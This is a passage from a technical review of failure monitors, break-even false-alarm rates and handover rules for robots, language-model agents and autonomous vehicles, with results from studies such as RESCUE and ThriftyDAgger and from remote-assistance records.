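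That cap can also hide large differences in collision probability. Suppose the task policy would collide with probability 50% and the fallback with probability 10%. Collisions fill the whole worst 5% in both cases, so the rule compares 1,000 with 1,010 and rejects the handover. The expected losses, 500 and 110, clearly favour it. Expected overshoots of the remaining budget would also favour it, provided the budget is well below 1,000.

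### Replaying failed robot runs

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on alarms is worthwhile for two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the robot and policy every eight or ten steps. They then ran 128,340 alternative continuations, or branches, from these checkpoints.

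In some branches the policy continued. In others the robot first followed a fixed recovery script in which it froze, lowered the arm and let go if the last gripper command called for it, drew back, and returned control to the policy. Small random changes to the arm movements made the branches differ. Each branch had only the time left in the original run, which ended at step 220. A checkpoint counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

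| Policy and test | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, varied tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The table counts failures with at least one recoverable checkpoint. For the first policy, 34 of the 66 failures had such a checkpoint when both options were available, so neither option had a good chance of saving the other 32 at any checkpoint. The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in the first row and reduced it in the last two.

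The random changes contributed to recovery even in the 14 failures that were recoverable by continuing. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues switched these changes off in the 61 failures that they could replay exactly, continuing never succeeded, but 31 of the failures still had checkpoints from which the script could recover.

A failure that was recoverable at first may no longer be when the alarm comes. For the first policy, the last recoverable checkpoint was typically at step 44 if the policy continued and step 64 if the script took over. One monitor, which counts how long the robot's hand has barely moved, raised its alarms at step 133 on average in failed runs. However, a late alarm is weak evidence against a monitor, because an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. Recoverability also doesn't always decline steadily,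 since the script's chance of success rose again after falling in 8 of 20 failures examined more closely.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

If the current attempt cannot succeed, stopping early can still save time. The simplest response is for the robot to stop, reset and try the task again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure every loss in resets and assume that the time for a typical successful run equals 0.1 resets. They then ask how many false alarms a monitor can raise before the total loss is greater than with no monitor.

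Catching a failure saves the time between the alarm and the end of the run. The robot needs a reset and another attempt either way. A false alarm wastes a run that would have succeeded, so it adds a reset and a new attempt but saves the rest of the interrupted run. Setting the total savings equal to the total losses gives the break-even rate:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1+c\,(t_{\text{fa}}-T_s)+C_{\text{never}}}.$$

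The symbols are:

- $f^*$ is the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor can interrupt before it stops paying.
- $p$ is the share of runs that fail without intervention.
- $d$ is the share of those failures that the monitor catches.
- $c$ is the cost of one time step, in resets.
- $T_f$ is the average length of the caught failures if nobody stops them, and $t_d$ is the average time of the alarm in them.
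- $t_{\text{fa}}$ is the average time of a false alarm, and $T_s$ is how long those runs would have taken to succeed.
- $C_{\text{never}}$ is the expected cost of completing the task, including retries, if the robot never stops early.

Suppose 10% of runs fail, the monitor catches all of them, each catch saves 0.3 resets and each false alarm loses 1.2. The break-even rate is then

$$f^* = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.3}{1.2} \approx 2.8\%.$$

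In 1,000 runs, the monitor saves 30 resets on the 100 failures. It loses 30 resets if it interrupts 25 of the 900 successes.

The robots had similarly little room for false alarms. A detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2% with π0.5. The monitor that detects lack of movement caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but so late that its break-even rate was only 1.0%. Its threshold was set for 5% false alarms, and its rate in the test was 7.25%. It added 0.08 resets per completed task to the 0.30 needed without any monitor.

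### Good detection scores and no savings

The other monitors looked for jerky movements, for disagreement between movements sampled from the same policy, or for signs of failure in the policy's internal activity. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged 15 combinations of monitor and test set by five conventional measures of detection and timing. The monitors did well in 61 of the 75 verdicts, though the verdicts overlap heavily and are not independent. When the researchers instead compared the loss from using each monitor with the loss from never intervening, none of the 15 combinations was demonstrably better. A decoy monitor with access to the true outcomes passed this test on all four test sets, so the test can identify a useful alarm.

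The detection scores partly reflected run length. All 262 failures were timeouts at step 220, so counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Using only the early part of each run lowered the lack-of-movement monitor's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.64.

There were problems beyond the target of 5% false alarms. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost on separate runs, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not produce a demonstrable saving with either policy on the varied tasks. Stopping looked worthwhile in some tests of the weakened policies. The largest estimated saving was 0.04 resets per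 completed task, in a test where 34% of runs failed.

### When a failure costs 100 resets

None of these monitors was a tail-risk critic, and the failures wasted time but broke nothing, so the result is a poor guide to a truck that might hit a car.

Suppose each failure in the worked example also does damage worth 100 resets unless the alarm stops the run in time. Catching a failure then saves 100.3 resets. A false alarm becomes more expensive too, because it leads to another attempt that may do damage. With a 10% failure rate and no monitor, the robot fails on average 1/9 times for each completed task, which adds 11.1 resets to $C_{\text{never}}$. A false alarm therefore loses 12.3 resets instead of 1.2, and the break-even rate is

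$$f^* = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{100.3}{12.3} \approx 91\%.$$

A monitor could interrupt nine out of ten good runs and still be no worse than having no monitor, though one that interrupted fewer would be far better. If it caught only half the failures, this break-even rate would be 45%. If it caught every failure but only after the damage was done, the rate would fall to 0.3%, lower than in the original example, because each false alarm would expose the robot to another dangerous attempt for almost no benefit.

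If the fallback safely finishes the task itself, there is no second attempt. If a false alarm then does as much harm as 1.2 resets, handing over in every run is better than never handing over, because the expected damage without a handover equals 10 resets per run. Severe harm can therefore justify many false alarms, but only if the warning comes in time and the fallback is safe.

### Language-model agents that did worse with warnings

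Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite two studies of language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step. The first, *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), trained a critic to predict failure and reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

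On a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%, while another, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70%. Nearly all the harm on these questions came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Even at its best threshold, a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, scored 3 percentage points below its result without a critic. Intervening only in runs that would have failed would still have raised success by just 4 to 8 points across the three agents.

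If $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failures that intervention rescues and $b$ the share of successes that it spoils, the success rate changes by $pr-(1-p)b$. Intervention therefore helps only if

$$p > \frac{b}{r+b}.$$

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the rates of failure, rescue and spoiling in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In one pilot on simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes. At those rates, intervention helps if the model fails more than 82% of the time, so the pilot results predicted a benefit. In the full test, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The formula for this threshold weights all failures equally, so a tail-risk version would have to weight each rescued or spoiled run by the severity of the failure avoided or caused.

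In the second study, *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain why a better risk score may not help. They replayed agents on household tasks up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among the states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46%. Quitting was best in 48%, because even the expert could not complete the task efficiently enough to justify a handover. If a state where handing over is best and a state where quitting is best have the same risk score, no threshold on that score can separate them.

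Zhang and colleagues found that calibrating the agent's confidence score did not improve the resulting decisions. Calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret, the average shortfall from the best of the three options, stayed at 0.318. When they kept the inputs and learning method fixed and trained the score to predict the result of a handover instead of the risk of failure, regret fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

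A further test of this idea used 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model as the fallback. A controller trained on the results of replayed handovers handed over in 35% of episodes and succeeded in 45%, compared with 48% and 37% for a controller that used only failure risk. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the fallback was the same model checking its own answer.

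Applying this to a tail-risk rule means training a second critic to predict what happens after a handover. Collecting the data roughly doubled the amount of simulation needed in these experiments, but in a separate test, a quarter of the extra replays gave 92% of the benefit.

### The same alarms with another fallback

Whether an alarm is useful can depend on the fallback. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) monitored a software-repair agent and stopped it when it seemed likely to fail. The agent solved 66.6% of the problems without a monitor and 66.8% when it restarted from scratch after an alarm. With the same alarms, it solved 71.8% when it could reuse the interrupted attempt's code changes after restarting. The researchers had set the threshold to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. That would be far too many under the penalties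 for stopping and resetting in *RESCUE*, but here many interrupted runs could succeed on the second attempt. The 71.8% figure does not account for the extra computing.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, found that simulated household robots benefit from revising their plans partway through. The robots plan many movements at once and normally carry them out without checking new camera images. A monitor predicts the camera images and raises an alarm if the actual ones differ too much. The same policy then revises the remaining movements and continues the attempt without a reset.

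The researchers disturbed the robots, for example by making an object slip, and compared several ways of revising the plan from the same moment of alarm. Replacing all the remaining movements had a rescue rate of 13.2% and a harm rate of 6.8%. The best method, which kept more of the old plan when the alarm was weak, had a rescue rate of 16.9% and a harm rate of 2.8%. In runs without added disturbances, the complete system raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%.

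The alarms also caught failures that the policy's own uncertainty did not reveal. Runs with low policy uncertainty but a high monitor score made up 25% of all runs and 48% of failures. Liu and colleagues found that 76% of these runs could still be recovered in time, but their chosen repair rescued only 31%.

### Replays for rare disasters

Testing a CVaR or chance rule in this way would take more branches per alarm, or a different way of counting them. *RESCUE* used 4 to 16 branches for most combinations of checkpoint and response. That is enough to distinguish a good chance of success from a poor one, but if a disaster has a 1% probability, there is an 85% chance that it won't occur in any of 16 branches.

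Researchers can find out whether a handover rule is worthwhile on average without estimating the risk precisely for every state. They could restore the state at each of 1,000 alarms and run ten branches with the handover and ten without it. If the handover reduced the risk of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, they would expect about 100 disasters without it and 10 with it. They would also have to record how severe each disaster was, since the handovers may be worthwhile only because they prevent the worst few.

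This works for a fallback that a computer can restart from a saved state, but a human driver who has already seen the hidden car would react differently the second time.

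## Studies of handover to human supervisors

When the fallback is a person, the threshold has to account for the supervisor's time as well as the risk. Unlike a stop action, which is always available and takes effect at once, a person may be busy with another robot, needs time to understand the situation, and may respond less readily after a run of false alarms.

### Supervisor burden

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on a supervisor as

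$$B = C\,(L + I).$$

Here $C$ is the expected number of times per episode that control passes to the person, $L$ is the delay from switching to the person and back, and $I$ is the average length of an intervention. Both $L$ and $I$ are in time steps. If switching takes 20 steps, ten interventions of 5 steps each have a burden of 250, while a single intervention of 50 steps has a burden of 70, although the person steers for 50 steps in both cases. When switching is slow, a few long handovers therefore have a lower burden than many short ones.

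The formula leaves out time spent watching. A supervisor who monitors a robot all day and never intervenes has a burden of zero.

### Two triggers and a budget

ThriftyDAgger trains robots to imitate human demonstrations and corrections, so it is not a reinforcement learner, but its handover rule uses a critic much like the one in *Recovery RL*. The critic estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if the task policy stays in control, and the risk score is one minus this estimate. The discount factor is 0.9999 and episodes in the main simulated task last at most 175 steps, so discounting lowers the estimate by less than 2%. Running out of time counts as failure, so the score measures the risk of not finishing the task rather than the risk of severe harm.

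The other trigger is novelty. Five networks learn from different samples of the demonstrations, and the novelty score is the variance of the actions they propose. The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold. It needs both scores because some familiar states, such as when a ring must go over a peg, leave little room for error.

The supervisor chooses a budget, which is the share of steps at which the robot should request help. For a budget of 1%, the system sets the risk threshold at the 99% quantile of the risk scores for states the robot has visited. It sets the novelty threshold in the same way. Each trigger can therefore fire at 1% of the recorded steps, and the two together at up to 2%. In the main simulated task, the measured rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

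Like the calibrated thresholds described earlier, this one depends only on the order of the scores. It controls how often the robot requests help but sets no limit on failures.

### A stricter threshold for returning control

The person keeps control until the risk score falls below the median of past scores and the person's action differs from the robot's proposed action by less than a separate limit. As in the cart-pole system, the gap between the risk thresholds for handover and return keeps control from switching back too soon.

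In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in language-model agents that did simulated household tasks with help from a stronger model rather than a person. When the agent requested help based on a single threshold for its estimated probability of failure, control switched back and forth, because each intervention briefly lowered the estimate and the weaker agent then got into difficulty again. With about one request per task, this rule succeeded in 42.5% of 40 tasks, compared with 47.5% for requests at random moments, a difference of only two tasks. A method that accounted for how each request would affect later steps succeeded in 62.5%, also with one request per task.

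The median can also cause problems in conditions that raise all the scores, such as heavy rain for a vehicle. The risk might never fall below the median for ordinary days, and the person could then not hand back control until the episode ended.

### What the robots achieved

The main simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues compared their method with three others. SafeDAgger hands control to the supervisor when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter threshold for returning control to the robot. With HG-DAgger, the person watches constantly and decides when to intervene.

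| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Handovers per episode | Human steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 85% | 4.0 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 55% | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 100% | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 100% | 1.4 | 21.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49% | 60% | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49% | 90% | 1.4 | 9.8 |

The last two columns cover successful episodes with help available. Each method was tested this way only 20 times, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

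With a budget of 1%, the person was in control for a fifth of all steps in these episodes, because the budget applies to the number of requests, not how long each one lasts. Whether the long interventions are worthwhile depends on the switching delay. If switching is instant, SafeDAgger has a slightly lower burden than ThriftyDAgger (19.5 versus 21.3). If switching takes ten steps, the burden is about 60 for SafeDAgger and 35 for ThriftyDAgger.

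Hoque and colleagues also had a da Vinci surgical robot lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by camera images. After training with their method, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with human help, which averaged 1.5 steps per attempt. After training with HG-DAgger, it succeeded in 10 alone and all 15 with help. A robot trained only on demonstrations never succeeded.

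### Ten people and three robots

In the user study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. Under the methods that request help, they played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help. A chime announced each request, and participants were told to respond immediately.

| Method | Tasks completed | Handovers | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | No card game |
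| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, but the comparison does not isolate the quality of its triggers, because its budget was 1% while the SafeDAgger threshold marked about 20% of states as unsafe. A stricter SafeDAgger threshold would have interrupted the card game less but might also have left more robots stuck.

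The robots received help in the order they requested it. That is reasonable when a delay only wastes time. In a fleet of vehicles, however, a car in serious danger could wait behind one that is unsure where to park, so the queue would need to account for both the risk and how soon the danger will arrive.

### What a fixed budget does on a dangerous day

Suppose a vehicle makes 10,000 decisions a day and its supervisor can handle 100 requests. On a quiet day, 9,900 decisions carry an accident risk of 0.01% and 100 carry a risk of 0.02%. On a stormy day, 9,500 carry a risk of 0.01%, 400 a risk of 5% and 100 a risk of 20%.

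| Rule | Requests on a quiet day | Requests on a stormy day | Expected accidents among the 5% risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% budget, recomputed for each day | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Fixed risk limit of 1% | 0 | 500 | 0 |

We assume that the supervisor prevents every accident after a request. Under the budget, the supervisor spends time on 100 decisions on the quiet day that would together cause 0.02 accidents on average. On the stormy day, the vehicle has to make 400 decisions with a 5% risk itself.

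If one day in five is stormy, the two rules produce the same number of requests over five days. The fixed limit prevents about twice as many accidents, but all 500 of its requests arrive on one day. If nobody can answer them, the vehicle should slow down or stop, and the designers should not raise the threshold to match the staff available.

Computing the quantile from a long history, as ThriftyDAgger does, reduces the problem but does not remove it. After many quiet days the threshold is low, so the first stormy day triggers all 500 requests and exceeds the budget fivefold. After a long stormy season the threshold is high, so the vehicle continues through moderate risks. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget over time, for example lowering it at night when fewer operators are available, but this would match the number of requests to staffing rather than to danger.

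The method of Min and colleagues assigns a penalty to each request for help and permits a request only if the expected gain in success outweighs the total penalty for all the additional requests that follow from it. The designers adjust the penalty until the average number of requests fits the budget. Because there is no fixed daily quota, difficult tasks can use more help than easy ones.

### The risk when the person is ready

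A person who receives a request cannot act on it at once, so the danger that matters is the danger at the moment the person is ready. The comparative rule described earlier can account for this if its two estimates change as follows:

```
r1 ← risk if the request goes out one step later
r2 ← risk if the request goes out now
if r1 − r2 > η:
    request help now
```

Both estimates must include the time before the person takes over, when the task policy or a safe waiting behaviour is in control. A critic's estimates would be far too optimistic if they were based on the fallback acting from the next step.

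If the truck approaching the junction at 15 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, an automatic stop needs about 23 metres. A driver who needs five seconds to take over travels 75 metres before braking, for a total of about 98. If the hidden car becomes visible when the truck is 60 metres away, the automatic stop works but the driver brakes too late. To give the driver enough time, the system would have to request a takeover before anyone can see the car.

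At that distance, the controller can only estimate the chance that a car is there. If a car is there in 1% of approaches, 99 out of 100 requests are unnecessary. A longer takeover time leads to more false alarms because the rule must act on a less certain forecast. If the false alarms slow the driver's response, the requests must go out even earlier.

Warning times should also be based on slow takeovers rather than the average. If a driver usually needs five seconds but takes more than ten one time in twenty, a warning seven seconds ahead will come too late at least 5% of the time. For remote supervisors, the connection adds further delay. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels almost four metres during a one-way delay of a quarter of a second.

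The ring experiment could not measure any of this, because the simulation paused until the person pressed a key. Participants did rate SafeDAgger as more frustrating and mentally demanding than ThriftyDAgger or LazyDAgger, and they felt that the robots kept requesting help in very similar situations. They were told to answer every request, so the study offers some evidence that repeated requests annoy people but does not show whether people would start to ignore alarms.

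The effect of such a loss of trust can be estimated from the earlier Gaussian example, in which a trigger point at the threshold caught 95% of dangerous steps and one a standard deviation higher caught 74% with far fewer false alarms. If a supervisor acts in time on 99% of alarms from the higher trigger point, the lower one is still safer as long as the supervisor acts in time on at least 77% of its alarms. A driving-simulator experiment that varied the false-alarm rate and measured response times could show whether real drivers act in time on more or less than 77% of alarms.

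### Protective controllers that act before the person

One way around the delay is to let an automatic controller respond first. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe such a system for simulated cars, called RAIL. It combines three warning signs, each scaled from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = 1-(1-0.3\,r_{\text{steer}})(1-0.4\,r_{\text{time}})(1-0.3\,r_{\text{lidar}}).$$

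They measure how far the car departs from its planned curve, how soon it would hit something, and how unusual the readings of its laser scanner (lidar) are. Above a score of 0.3, RAIL mixes the task policy's action $a$ with the action $\tilde a$ of a protective controller, which may limit the speed, brake or correct the steering:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,\tilde a.$$

The protective controller's share $\lambda$ grows with the risk, and a person can override the result at any time.

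The score is neither an accident probability nor a tail measure. Under its weights, only an imminent collision can trigger the protection by itself. If the other two signs are at zero, even the most extreme steering fault or lidar reading gives a score of at most 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold.

Blending two controllers' actions makes the transition smoother than a full handover, but the average of two safe actions can be dangerous. If one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, an equal mixture steers the car straight into it. The risk is smaller with controllers that mainly slow the car down.

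In ordinary simulated traffic, RAIL did about as well as HAIM-DRL, an earlier method that learns from human takeovers. Both completed 85% of test drives, with 0.75 and 0.76 safety violations per drive. The difference appeared when Wasif and colleagues attacked the cars:

| Attack | Method | Human took over | Collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| False steering and pedal commands | HAIM-DRL | 74% | 65% |
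| False steering and pedal commands | RAIL | 37% | 34% |
| Phantom obstacle in the lidar data | HAIM-DRL | 17% | 20% |
| Phantom obstacle in the lidar data | RAIL | 3% | 11% |

Takeovers and accidents both fell, which suggests that the protective controllers prevented trouble. A fall in takeovers alone could have meant that the system had become worse at involving the person. RAIL learns which controller to use partly from whether a person takes over soon afterwards, and counts no takeover as a success. If the supervisor is inattentive, it could therefore learn to treat a poor response as a good one. Wasif and colleagues leave operators' workload to future study.

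### Automating most of the interventions

Robots that learn by trial and error often need a person to rescue them during training. In HIL-SERL, an established method of this kind, an operator watches the robot and corrects it whenever necessary. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, automate many of these corrections. Their trigger is a lack of progress:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,(\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}),$$

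where $V_t$ is the estimated progress towards the goal, $\Delta V$ its change in one step, $\epsilon$ the expected gain per step and $\gamma_r$ a factor that gives older steps less weight. The score rises when the robot remains stuck for several steps. A learned recovery policy then steers it towards a promising state from earlier rescues.

Across five tasks with a real robot arm, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, and the success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. But this trigger is not designed for rare disasters, and it would give no warning if a robot made steady progress until it suddenly broke something. Deng and colleagues say a person is still needed for rare or unsafe failures, and that a poor progress estimate can make the recovery start too early or too late.

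The successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), also learns when to give control back. A scheduler chooses among three options: the task policy, a controller that steers towards the path of a successful demonstration, and a program that carries out the task from preset movements. Using the controller or the program counts as assistance and carries a small penalty. At intervals, the task policy must also work without assistance for a short period, which becomes longer after several good results in a row and shorter if the robot strays too far or needs a safety stop. Without these periods, a scheduler that had come to rely on assistance might never collect evidence that the policy had improved.

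Human control fell to 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL and 18.84% for the first UniIntervene. The average success rate was 89.67%, six percentage points above both. However, people and automatic assistance together controlled 56.04% of the steps. Most of the drop in human control came from replacing the person with other controllers, not from letting the task policy act without intervention. On a ring-moving task, though, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

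The 0.77% counts only the steps in which a person steered. Someone must still notice when the robot is about to do damage and override it. An operator who almost never has to act may find it hard to stay attentive, and the formula for supervisor burden does not include this difficulty.

### Records from robots and vehicles in use

Intervention rates are hard to compare between similar experiments. Deng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard with the same model of robot arm. Both measured a success rate of 85%, but the person controlled 30.5% of the training steps in one study and 63.1% in the other. Differences in set-up or operators' habits could explain the gap, but the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

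Companies with driverless vehicles publish much less. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how often remote staff assist their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing and that figures from different companies are not comparable, in a reply that appears with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). That is a fair objection to ranking companies by a single number, but common definitions would resolve much of it. Markey has also urged federal safety officials to investigate, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

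The closest thing to a public rate of assistance requests is Waymo's staffing figure. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week, or at most 106 seconds of staff time per ride (Waymo, 2026). This figure doesn't determine how often vehicles requested help. If an average request took 30 seconds, there would be about 3.5 requests per ride if the agents were always busy, and about one request every three rides if they were busy a tenth of the time.

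These requests also differ from the handovers in most of the experiments, because remote staff generally advise the vehicle and do not drive it. Reuters reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that Waymo told Congress its staff had never moved a robotaxi remotely in US road operations. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora's driverless trucks must not depend on a human answer for their safety. If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. This suits the limits of human response, because the automatic fallback deals with the immediate danger and the person helps with what to do next.

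Remote assistants can give wrong answers. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In a log that counted only requests and replies, this exchange would appear as an answered request.

Even an exact request rate would be weak evidence about a threshold. A fall from ten requests per 1,000 miles to five could result from a better task policy, easier roads or a higher threshold that misses more dangers. To distinguish these causes, a company would have to record the risk score at every step, with or without a request, along with the threshold in force, the response time and the outcome. Analysts could then estimate how many requests a different threshold would have produced, and check whether accidents without a request had followed low scores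 or scores just below the threshold. As with calibration runs under the combined policy, the logs would not show which handovers had prevented an accident.
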